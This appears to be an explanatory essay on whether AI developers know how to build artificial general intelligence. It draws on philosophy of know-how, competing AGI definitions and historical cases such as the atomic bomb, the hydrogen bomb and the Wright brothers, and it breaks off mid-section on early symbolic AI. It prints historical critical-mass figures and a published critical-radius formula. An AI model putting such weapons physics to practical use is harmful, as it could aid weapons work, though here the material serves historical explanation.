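# Do AI developers know how to build artificial general intelligence? Claims, track records and evidence

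## What it means to know how to build AGI

In January 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote in his blog essay *Reflections* that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, unlike a chess program, which exceeds them at one task. The term goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues. In the 1990s, only a small fringe group worked on such systems, and colleagues thought these researchers slightly mad. Several of the largest technology companies now name AGI as their goal.

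Altman was writing about knowing how to build AGI, which OpenAI had not yet done; in the same essay he describes the company as getting closer to AGI. Judging his claim requires knowing what a developer must have for it to be true, and what could count as evidence while no such system exists.

### From possibility to a working system

Believing that AGI is possible doesn't commit anyone to a method for building it. Similarly, a town council may believe that a strait nobody has ever bridged can be bridged, because nothing in physics forbids a span of that length, without having chosen a design. The usual reason for believing AGI is possible is that the human brain is a physical system that already has general intelligence. Altman says that he and his colleagues founded OpenAI because they believed AGI was possible.

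A theory goes further. For the bridge, it is the mechanics of cables, which an engineer can use to work out how tension grows with span. It doesn't cover practical matters such as where to buy the wire. For AGI, a theory is an account of what general intelligence is, or why a certain method should produce it.

A roadmap lists what builders need, some of which may not exist yet. For a bridge, the list might include piers in deep water, a deck that does not twist in the wind, and a wire stronger than any on the market. Builders can write an honest and detailed list without having done the hard part, since they can list "stronger wire" whether it is one year away or fifty.

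A recipe for a bridge consists of drawings, grades of steel, the order of work and the calculations behind them, in enough detail that a competent contractor with the money could build the bridge without a new invention. The working system is the bridge itself, which inspectors can test by parking loaded lorries on it and measuring how far it sags. A working AGI would likewise be a built system that people can test against a stated definition.

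The stages need not come in this order. Masons built arches for centuries before anyone could explain why they stood, so a developer may have a recipe without a theory of intelligence. The line between a roadmap and a recipe is also blurry. Engineers building a large bridge always meet problems they did not foresee in the drawings, but they solve them on site and nobody concludes that they didn't know how to build it. Disputes about whether developers know how to build AGI are often about whether the remaining problems can be solved in this way or require something that hasn't been invented yet.

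Knowing how to build something means having a recipe and good reason, before building it, to expect the recipe to work. By this definition, Altman was claiming that OpenAI had a recipe for AGI. If even one necessary component had not yet been invented in January 2025, the company had only a roadmap.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what it is to know how to do something. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* lays out his arguments, one of which is a regress. If acting intelligently required first consulting a truth, then consulting that truth intelligently would require first consulting another, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle also argued that no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever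 one. Most readers take him to have held that know-how is an ability, a set of dispositions shown in performance.

That view is awkward for anyone who claims to know how to build something for the first time, because they have no performance to point to. A developer can show skill only at related tasks, such as training a language model larger than its last one, and must then argue that building AGI is more of the same kind of work.

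Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, rejected Ryle's division. They argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that. On this view, a person knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. An obvious objection is that a pupil could believe an instructor who points at a swimmer and truly says, "that is a way in which you could swim too", and still not know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that she must grasp the way practically. Critics find this answer obscure, or suspect that it relies on the notion of ability that Ryle used. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing a practical grasp to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the machine can already execute. This is close to the idea of a recipe in which the builder can carry out every step.

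On this account, a developer can know how to build AGI before building it, as a walker can know the way to a village she has never visited. The account also shows that "we know how to build AGI" is ambiguous. A speaker may be expressing confidence that some method exists and that someone will find it, or claiming to know of a particular method that leads to AGI. Only the second is a claim to know-how, but investors and journalists can easily hear it when the speaker has grounds only for the first.

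Three smaller points from the same literature apply to companies. Philosophers on Stanley and Williamson's side of the debate hold that a pianist who has lost her arms still knows how to play. By the same reasoning, a developer that lacks the chips or money for a training run may still know how to carry it out. (Ryle's followers reply that she keeps a general ability and has lost only the opportunity to use it, a distinction that makes little difference for a developer.) Know-how also comes in degrees, so a roadmap with two gaps is partial know-how, which is still valuable. Finally, a group can know how to do something that none of its members knows how to do alone, as when two people make a risotto together although only one of them can season it. OpenAI could therefore know how to build AGI without any one employee knowing the whole process.

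The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi added that people know more than they can tell. He called this tacit knowledge, and the standard example is a cyclist who cannot say how she keeps her balance. Much of the skill in a research laboratory is probably tacit, learned by working next to someone who has it. Other teams may therefore fail to reproduce a published method even though the original team knows how to do it. Tacit knowledge is also a convenient excuse, because outsiders cannot tell whether a team that claims it is bluffing until the team demonstrates the skill.

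### Why a lucky success is not prior knowledge

Building AGI would not by itself show that a developer had known how to build it. If a contractor guesses at the cable thickness for a bridge and the bridge stands, that shows the method worked, but not that the contractor knew beforehand that it would. The same would be true of a developer that reached AGI by betting on a method it had no good reason to trust, even if what its chief executive had said two years earlier proved accurate.

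In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking does it. Joe does not mind smoke, but her tapping on the cigarette packet annoys him, and she does this without noticing whenever she smokes. She succeeds every time, so her success is not luck in the ordinary sense, yet most people would deny that she knows how to annoy him. A developer could be in her position if it credited its results to the size of its models when some accident of its data had caused them. The developer would discover the mistake when it changed the data.

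A case from Yuri Cath suggests that a belief that is true by luck can be enough for know-how. Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a manual whose disgruntled author filled it with wrong instructions, except on the one page Charlie happens to read. Cath thinks that Charlie now knows how to change a bulb, and many readers agree, though an experimental study of people's judgements about such cases gave mixed results. Charlie found the right instructions by luck, but anyone can confirm that they work by trying them on another bulb. A recipe for the first AGI can't be checked against earlier successes, so the grounds for trusting it have to come from elsewhere. This is why the definition of know-how above requires grounds as well as a correct recipe.

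### Running a procedure without understanding its product

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers write the training code and choose the text, and the code then changes the numbers a little at a time so that the model predicts the text better. The engineers don't write the final numbers themselves, and they can't tell by reading them why the model answers as it does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this point in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025. He wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and that they are right to be concerned.

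This gap differs from the one Polanyi described, in which a cyclist cannot put her procedure into words. An AI developer can write down its whole procedure as code and still be unable to explain what the procedure produces. But knowing how to do something is different from knowing how to explain it, as several of the philosophers in the Ryle debate insist. Brewers, for example, made good beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Critics who treat Amodei's admission as proof that developers do not know what they are doing therefore go too far.

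But because the brewer doesn't know why his method works, he has to brew a batch to find out whether a new kind of beer will turn out well. An engineer who understands why her bridge stands can calculate whether one twice as long will stand too. A developer in the brewer's position can have excellent grounds for expecting the next model to be like the last one but somewhat better, and much weaker grounds for expecting it to have an ability that no earlier model had. The developer can only rely on the trend across past models, which may not continue.

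### What the word AGI picks out

People do not agree on what AGI is, although the discussion so far assumes they do. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

According to Time, OpenAI has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", wording that comes from its 2018 charter. This defines AGI by results in the labour market, but leaves open which humans the system must outperform, how to count "most", and whether physical work counts. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a stricter version, the "Economic Turing Test" of Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. An AI agent passes the test for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI,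 and Mann sets the threshold at half of all jobs, weighted by pay. He prefers to call AI that reaches this threshold "transformative AI".

Fletcher and Khan also discuss leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion of profit, which is a measure of commercial success rather than technical capability. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on this figure. Fletcher and Khan note that such a threshold can reward both parties for delay or vagueness while the technology itself stays the same. The partnership's terms also require independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI.

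Academic definitions are based on human cognitive abilities rather than paid work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests, and gives each a weight of 10%. A score of 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned the full 10 points in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none in long-term memory storage, because it did not retain new experience in the way the tests require. A system with full marks in the other nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90%, which may overstate how close it is to AGI if nobody knows how to supply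 the missing ability.

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, avoid that difficulty by not adding up scores. They also use ten faculties, but different ones: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then plot the share of people the system beats in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues say that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample covers everything that people can do. They want tasks that the developer has not seen, and an outside party to audit both tasks and results. They also propose testing the whole system, including its harness, the software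 that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated calls. They concede that the same model will then look more or less intelligent depending on its harness. Nobody could run the full test when the paper came out in March 2026, because, by the paper's own account, good tasks were largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Verdicts on GPT-4 differ widely. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the day could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Elon Musk claims in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 is a form of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a score of 27%. The definitions could also produce conflicting verdicts on future systems. Speed counts for 10 points in the Hendrycks score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately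 from their ten faculties, so a slow but otherwise complete system could do well on all ten faculties and still fall short of a full Hendrycks score. A system with a perfect Hendrycks score might still not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised professional knowledge. They call their target human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI".

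*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the psychological meaning of "general intelligence", which since 1904 has referred to the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. By that standard, language models as a group already qualify. Across 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in people. The samples are small, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. The psychological term also describes how abilities correlate across a population, whereas developers who promise AGI are making a claim about a single machine.

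*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a more systematic comparison, testing against several families of definition the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions that consider only task performance. It failed under those based on psychological test batteries, stages of capability or how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be settled under economic definitions because there was not enough evidence that AI had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and says that others would have to repeat the exercise. The pattern is still plausible, and it means that a developer who can choose the definition after seeing the system has a good chance of finding one under which the system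 counts as AGI.

### Is a claim about AGI meaningless without a list of tasks?

Majumdar (2026) expresses this complaint mathematically in *The Relativity of AGI*. He defines a system A as AGI only relative to four other things: a family of tasks T, a probability distribution μ that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of computing power, time and other resources. The definition, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), requires A to have nine properties, including breadth, transfer of learning from one task to another, and robustness. Breadth means that on a task drawn at random from μ, the system reaches a threshold score θ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

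Majumdar's main argument applies to any system that does better on one task than on another. If the distribution μ₁ contains only the task it does better on, μ₂ contains only the other task, and the thresholds are set between the two scores, the system meets the performance requirements under μ₁ and misses them under μ₂. Majumdar therefore concludes that, when no distribution is given, the claim "A is AGI" is undefined, which he distinguishes from false.

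It is reasonable to ask people who make claims about AGI to specify a distribution of tasks, just as an engineer who calls a bridge strong should state the load. But Majumdar's theorem shows less than it seems to, because his definition already includes the distribution, so the verdict unsurprisingly depends on it. A claim can also be made definite without a distribution. One of his own results is that a system's worst average score over all possible distributions on a finite list of tasks equals its score on its single worst task. "At least as good as a typical adult at every task on this list" is therefore a definite claim with no weighting in it. Majumdar considers such worst-case standards but sets them aside because adding one very hard task to the list would make any system fail, which is a reason to choose the list carefully.

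He also claims that an arbitrarily small shift in the mix of tasks can destroy AGI status, but his proof does not support this. The proof mixes in a share η of tasks that the system fails, and it needs η to be larger than the tolerance δ. If a system fails 2% of tasks and the tolerance is 10%, no shift of less than 8 percentage points can break the breadth requirement. His claim holds only for a system already at the edge of its tolerance.

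According to the paper's last group of results, on undecidability, no computable procedure could certify AGI correctly in every case. Such results apply to a single method that must work for all possible programs. Examiners can still test one particular system on a large sample of tasks and report an error margin. The paper does not show that AGI is impossible or that a given developer does not know how to build it. A developer can meet the objection by specifying which tasks it means, how well the system must do them and with what resources. OpenAI's charter partly does this, since "economically valuable work" names a family of tasks and suggests weighting them by pay, but it gives no threshold beyond "most" and no resource limit.

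### Six questions for a claim to know-how

A developer who has a recipe for AGI and good grounds for trusting it should be able to give a good answer to each of the following questions before the system exists. A poor answer to one of them does not prove the developer's claim false.

1. Is the target defined so that failure is possible? The developer should fix the definition before it builds, in terms that would let an unsuccessful system fail. "AGI as we have traditionally understood it" passes only if the tradition is clear enough to exclude something.

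2. Are the missing pieces named? A developer with a recipe can list the work that remains and say why none of it needs a new invention. One that names an unsolved problem has a roadmap, and its candour makes the roadmap easier to assess.

3. Were results predicted before building? An advance prediction, with a number in it, separates the engineer from the man with the wire cutters. It counts for more when the outcome was not what everybody expected anyway.

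4. Have parts worked at smaller scale? A model span in a wind tunnel is evidence about the full bridge if the forces grow in a known way. For AI the difficulty lies in that condition, since an ability may fail to appear at all in a small system, or may appear there and get no further.

5. Can outsiders check or repeat it? Independent verification means a check by people who do not depend on the claimant and who have enough access to find the claim false. Repetition by a rival team is better still, because it shows that the recipe works in other hands, but trade secrecy often rules it out.

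6. How did the claimant's earlier claims fare? Someone who has repeatedly said what would be built, and by when, has left a record that others can score. It matters most where the answers to the other five are thin and the listener is in effect taking the speaker's word.

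## Nuclear weapons and the first aeroplane: know-how before and without proof

We now know who was right in some older disputes about know-how. During the 1940s, overlapping groups of physicists worked on three kinds of nuclear weapon. They trusted their uranium bomb enough to use it without a full test. They had a detailed design for a plutonium bomb but insisted on testing it. Some of them were confident about an early design for a hydrogen bomb that could not have worked. By contrast, the Wright brothers had an aeroplane that flew, but for several years many experts thought they were bluffing.

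### The uranium bomb

Uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, splits when a neutron hits its nucleus. This fission releases energy and, on average, more than two new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. Above a certain size, the critical mass, fission produces more neutrons than escape, and the reaction grows until the metal blows itself apart. The gun-type bomb was designed to pass that size quickly. *Hans in War and Peace*, in Physics Today, describes a short artillery barrel that fired one piece of uranium, slightly below the critical mass, into another. The first gun-type bomb ever exploded was the one the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945.

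Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made the first estimate of the critical mass in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They had no measurements of how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, so they guessed that its fission cross-section (the target area a nucleus presents to a neutron) was 10 barns, or 10⁻²³ square centimetres. A neutron would then travel 2.6 centimetres on average before causing a fission. Assuming that each fission released 2.3 neutrons, they calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A ball of the metal with that radius weighs about 600 grams.

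The correct figure is 46 kilograms, about 77 times the Frisch-Peierls estimate, according to Mark Chadwick (2021) in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. Frisch and Peierls assumed a cross-section of 10 barns, but the true value is about 1.2 barns. Their radius was about four times too small, and because mass grows with the cube of the radius, their mass was more than seventy times too small. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends 10 barns as a reasonable guess for the time. Chadwick, however, finds it strange that Frisch and Peierls overlooked a measurement by Merle Tuve, which had appeared in a paper they knew.

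James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, did remember Tuve's measurement. Tuve had bombarded natural uranium with neutrons too slow to split much of the common isotope, so the fissions must have come from uranium-235, which implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns. Chadwick suspected that this was too low, since the nucleus itself has an area of about 1.7 barns, and set up experiments at Liverpool to check. Over the next three years, estimates of the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 changed a great deal.

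| Date | Source of the estimate | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD, the British committee on the bomb | 9 kg (most likely) to 43 kg (pessimistic) |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | 2–100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at Los Alamos | 60 kg |
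| 1943 | Hans Bethe, at Los Alamos | 83 kg |
| Today | Computer simulation | 46 kg |

Los Alamos was the laboratory in New Mexico where Oppenheimer's staff designed the bombs. Their formula for the critical radius r was:

r = (π/√3) × f / (n√((ν − 1)σ_F σ_T)), where f = 1/(1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σ_F/σ_T)

Here n is the number of nuclei per unit volume, ν is the average number of neutrons released per fission, σ_F is the fission cross-section, and σ_T is a cross-section for all collisions that absorb or deflect a neutron. Without the correction f, Oppenheimer's figure would have been 200 kilograms instead of 60. With modern values for the constants, the formula gives 55 kilograms and a radius only 6% too large.

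The physicists already had a good theory, and much of their work consisted of measuring ν and the two cross-sections. They took four university accelerators apart, rebuilt them at Los Alamos, and developed ways to measure extremely small samples. At the start, the uncertainties often exceeded 25–50%; by 1945 they were often below 5–10%. In the meantime, their fission cross-sections were too high and their neutron counts too low, but by luck the two errors largely cancelled. From late 1944, they had enough enriched uranium to check their predictions on actual spheres of the metal.

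Some physicists had been confident well before this. In October 1941 James Chadwick told two American visitors that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99% chance of producing an explosion. Arthur Compton's National Academy committee called the prospect "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be", although it could only estimate the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms. This confidence had some basis despite the wide range. If fast neutrons readily cause fission and each fission releases more than two neutrons, some critical mass exists, and its exact value determines how much uranium the builders need.

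But the 99% depended on a condition that nobody could meet in 1941. Frisch and Peierls had proposed separating the isotopes in about 100,000 heated tubes, which they thought would yield 100 grams a day, and they thought no other method could do the job. The project ended up relying heavily on Y-12, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that used electromagnets. In 1941, then, the physicists had a roadmap with one very large gap, which they had identified, and by the summer of 1945 they had a recipe. They thought they could do without a full test, which would have used up nearly all the enriched uranium in existence.

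### The plutonium bomb and the Trinity test

Los Alamos planned a gun-type bomb for plutonium as well. By 1942 chemists had produced only 2 micrograms of purified plutonium oxide, and a year later physicists could still only guess at many of the metal's properties. Plutonium from reactors contained a second isotope, plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split spontaneously. Neutrons from this splitting would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would blow apart with a small fraction of the intended force. This made the gun design, which was sound for uranium, useless for plutonium, but nobody could measure the impurity until reactors had made enough of the metal.

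Bethe, who led the laboratory's Theoretical Division, writes in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* that the laboratory turned to implosion in the early summer of 1944. He wrote this history in 1954 but published it only in 1982. In an implosion bomb, a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium. By the formula above, the critical radius is inversely proportional to density. Mass is proportional to density times the cube of the radius, so the critical mass falls with the square of the density. Squeezing the metal to twice its normal density cuts the critical mass to a quarter, so a ball that was safely below the critical mass can exceed it.

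The uncertainty was mostly about the squeezing. The explosives had to drive the ball inward equally from every side, since a lopsided push would deform the metal without compressing it much. The physicists had to calculate how materials behave at such pressures. The chain reaction also had to start close to the moment of greatest compression. Teams could test explosives and detonators separately, but they could test the whole sequence only in a bomb with a plutonium core, and plutonium spheres did not become available until February or March 1945. The Trinity test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 showed that the sequence worked, and the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki three weeks later used the same method.

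The laboratory insisted on testing one design but released the other untested, in the same summer and under the same wartime pressure. This is good reason to think its staff based their confidence on what each design still depended on, and not just on how much they wanted it to work.

### Edward Teller's Super

A hydrogen bomb gets energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join together. Fusion needs very high temperatures, which a fission bomb can supply. *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026) credits Enrico Fermi with this idea, while Bethe credits Edward Teller, who became its main champion. In Teller's original design, later known as the classical Super, a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The burning deuterium would then heat and ignite the fuel next to it, like a flame travelling along a fuse. This works only if fusion produces heat faster than the fuel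 loses it.

In April 1946 physicists met at Los Alamos to review the design. Their report concluded that a Super would probably work, although only a test of the complete weapon could prove it. Teller's group had done the calculations behind this conclusion. Bethe, who was not there, believed that the organisers partly wanted to leave a record for later researchers, since most of those involved were going back to universities. He also explains that the calculations were weak because no computer of the time could handle the full problem and the simplified versions left out many important factors.

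The gap became urgent when the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in 1949. Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a full-scale programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission's advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme, partly because they doubted that the design would work. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. There was then no clear technical programme to follow, as Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

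Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, checked part of the design on his own initiative. Working without high-speed computers, he and his colleague Cornelius Everett soon found that the 1946 calculations were wrong. The Super would need a huge amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses more easily than deuterium but is very rare in nature. That summer Ulam and Fermi found further difficulties.

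Most of the laboratory was meanwhile preparing a fusion experiment for Greenhouse, a series of tests in the Pacific. Bethe divides the work on the Super into two problems, which he describes only vaguely because the details were secret. The experiment addressed one of them, and Ulam's calculations had left the other without a solution. The experiment succeeded in May 1951 and, according to Chadwick, produced the first sustained burning of deuterium and tritium. Bethe reports that most of the Los Alamos staff had expected the success and considered it irrelevant, because it had no bearing on the unsolved problem. Anyone who judged the Super by this result would have wrongly thought it was close to working.

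By the time of the test, they had a different design. Between October 1950 and January 1951 Teller had proposed several complicated ways to save the Super, none of them promising. In February Ulam suggested using a fission explosion to compress a separate stage of fusion fuel inside the same casing. Nuclei in denser fuel collide more often, so the fuel burns faster. Teller saw that radiation from the fission bomb could compress the fuel. The two men reported the idea on 9 March, and within about a month Teller had worked out its second half, with Frederic de Hoffmann checking the calculations. The advisers who had opposed the Super supported this design at once. The laboratory still had to solve major problems in early 1952, but it exploded the first full-scale device, Mike, on schedule on 1 November 1952.

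Bethe compares the surprise of the 1951 idea to that of the discovery of fission. He thinks concentrated work on the Super would never have led to the idea, and that administrators would be foolish to count on a similar miracle in other projects. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, could have passed on only the mistaken assumptions and unfinished calculations of Teller's group about the hydrogen bomb. Soviet engineers could not have built the bomb from even a perfect copy of those plans.

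Teller's defenders also have a case, because he insisted for nearly a decade that a hydrogen bomb was possible and then helped to invent one. Chadwick quotes Harold Brown and Michael May, both former directors of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, who thought that his persistence through many false starts justified calling him the father of the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Work of Many Men* reports that Teller credited an imaginative suggestion by Ulam and a fine calculation by de Hoffmann, although in his memoirs he dismissed Ulam's suggestion as far from original. Bethe was not a neutral witness either, since he wrote his history in some anger at the treatment of Oppenheimer and admits that he had hoped to prove the hydrogen bomb impossible.

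Even so, Bethe doesn't blame Teller for the errors of 1946, since adequate computers did not exist. He criticises Teller for leading the country into a large programme based on calculations that he must have known were very incomplete. The success of 1952 does not rebut this criticism, because in 1949 Teller was right that someone could build a hydrogen bomb but did not know how to build one.

Even after 1952, the designers could not reliably predict how large an explosion a hydrogen bomb would produce, although they knew how to make it explode. In March 1954 they tested their first deliverable hydrogen bomb, in a shot called Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of six megatons and got 15, according to a picture caption in the Bulletin's online edition of Bethe's *1950* (2025).

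### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. They had applied for patents nine months earlier, according to *They Wouldn't Believe* (Harper's Magazine, 1955), so they had written down a method before the machine flew. They had also tested their ideas on gliders. In 1904 they made 105 flights near their home in Dayton, Ohio. On 5 October 1905 they flew 24½ miles in a single flight, farther than all the flights of 1904 combined.

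Three months after that flight, Scientific American's editors still did not believe it. In January 1906 they published *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, a response to a letter from the Wrights to a French army captain that a Paris motoring paper had printed. They noted that Samuel Langley, a far better-known experimenter, had never successfully launched his man-carrying machine. Even his model had flown no more than 1.6 kilometres, and the Wrights were claiming 38. The editors also thought American reporters would have discovered such flights near a fairly large town. They asked why the brothers wanted to sell the invention to France for a million francs when their own government was the obvious buyer, and complained that the Wrights would neither publish proof nor fly in public.

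These were fair questions but weak evidence of a hoax. Langley's failure showed only that Langley did not know how to build a working aeroplane. Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016) reports that the Wrights had in fact written to the US government and military, which ignored them. They were secretive because they did not yet have a patent and feared that others would copy the machine. Frauds would have been secretive too, so the Wrights' secrecy did little to show whether their claim was true.

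The editors had declared the Wrights' flights unbelievable in January 1906, but they changed their minds through correspondence later that year, although the Wrights did not fly at all in 1906. In March the brothers gave the Aero Club of America the names of 17 people who had seen them fly. *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) reports that the magazine sent all 17 a list of questions and received 11 replies. The magazine also printed *Chanute on the Wright Brothers' Achievement in Aerial Navigation* (1906), in which Octave Chanute, an engineer who knew the brothers, answered the editor's request to verify a statement he had made about their work. In December it ran an editorial titled *Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane* (1906).

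Other doubters needed to see more, and by 1909 they no longer had to take the Wright brothers' word that they could fly. A leading German aeronautical journal had called the flights an American bluff. In the spring of 1908, newspaper correspondents and photographers went to North Carolina to report on new test flights, according to a report reprinted in Scientific American's *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago*. That September the brothers published *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* (1908), their first popular account of how they had succeeded. According to a later statement of theirs, reprinted with *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* (1906), they flew in 1908 and 1909 before American officials in Washington and before the rulers of England, France, Spain, Italy and Germany.

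### Builders who doubted themselves

Builders themselves have also failed to foresee success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, collects examples in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised the first one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting net energy from splitting atoms "moonshine".

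Yudkowsky argues that a researcher who does not see how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. He expects this to be true of AGI too, so he does not expect any sign of its approach that everyone will accept the way they accept a fire alarm. Teller's despair in January 1951, weeks before the idea that saved his programme, fits this pattern well.

Yudkowsky acknowledges, though, that success came soon in all of these examples, and that many people who thought powered flight was decades away were right when they said so. One reader replied that someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the roll that succeeds. A builder can therefore be surprised by success without having reasoned badly.

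In 1901 Wilbur Wright correctly believed that he did not yet know how to build an aeroplane, but he misjudged how soon he would learn. His example shows that AGI is not necessarily far off just because a developer does not yet know how to build it. It does not support a developer's claim to know how already, and Teller's example from 1949 is a reason to be cautious about such claims.

### How far the comparison with AGI holds

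Almost everyone accepted the criteria for a successful bomb or aeroplane, but AGI has no such agreed criteria. Witnesses at Trinity, for example, didn't need to agree on a definition of an explosion. Bomb builders did sometimes argue about labels. Strauss maintained that the Soviet Union had tested a true hydrogen bomb in August 1953, a claim that helped to justify the American programme. Bethe, who chaired the committee that analysed the test, denied it, but both men could discuss the same measurements of the explosion.

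The bomb designers had a theory that let them calculate a critical mass from a few measured constants. Nobody has an equation for calculating, from an AI system's properties, the point at which it becomes generally intelligent. James Chadwick could be 99% sure of an explosion that nobody had seen because he could use the theory to predict how a bomb would behave from measurements of laboratory samples. A developer who claims similar confidence about AGI needs another reason to think they know how to get there from present systems.

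The aeroplane is a closer comparison, because the Wrights succeeded without a complete theory of flight. They learned much of what they needed from gliders, which let them work on lift and control before adding an engine. A developer might also reach AGI by experiment. But it would have to show that it has identified the parts of the problem as well as the Wrights had, and that success with the parts carries over to the whole.

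The Greenhouse experiment succeeded, but the central design of the programme it belonged to had already failed. The people who understood this had asked which problem the experiment addressed. An AI system's very high score on a new mathematics test may be a similar kind of success. If the doubtful part of a plan for AGI is learning from experience over months, even an impressive score is weak evidence that the plan will work.

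Independent checking is possible both before and after a system exists, but it takes different forms. Scientific American's witnesses could confirm the Wrights' flights without learning how the machine worked, so a developer with a finished system can't easily refuse a test on grounds of trade secrecy. Before a system exists, someone has to examine the reasoning instead. Ulam could do this in 1950, when an outside scientist could not, because he worked inside the laboratory, had access to its secrets and was free to tell Teller that he was wrong.

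The question about past record would have been the most misleading of the six questions to put to a claim of know-how in these cases. Los Alamos had built two successful fission weapons before it began serious work on the Super, and Teller was one of the most gifted physicists of his time, whereas the Wrights were bicycle makers. A good record shows that a team can carry out difficult work, but the Super needed an idea that nobody had yet found, and Los Alamos could not plan when someone would find it.

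## Newell and Simon's symbolic programs, and the record of AI forecasts since

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create". He said that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Simon was a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and had written the talk with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The printed version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contained four predictions with a ten-year deadline. Like the Los Alamos staff after the Greenhouse experiment, the two men had already had a real success. They thought it bore on the central problem, whereas most of the Los Alamos staff did not think this of their own success.

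### Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon had worked with Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, on a program called Logic Theorist. It looked for proofs of theorems from chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem, using a few axioms and whatever it had already proved. It first looked for a known formula that would become the theorem if other expressions replaced its letters. If that failed, it looked for a known formula of the form "A implies B", where B was the theorem, and then tried to prove A. It could also prove "A implies C" by finding a B such that A implies B and B implies C.

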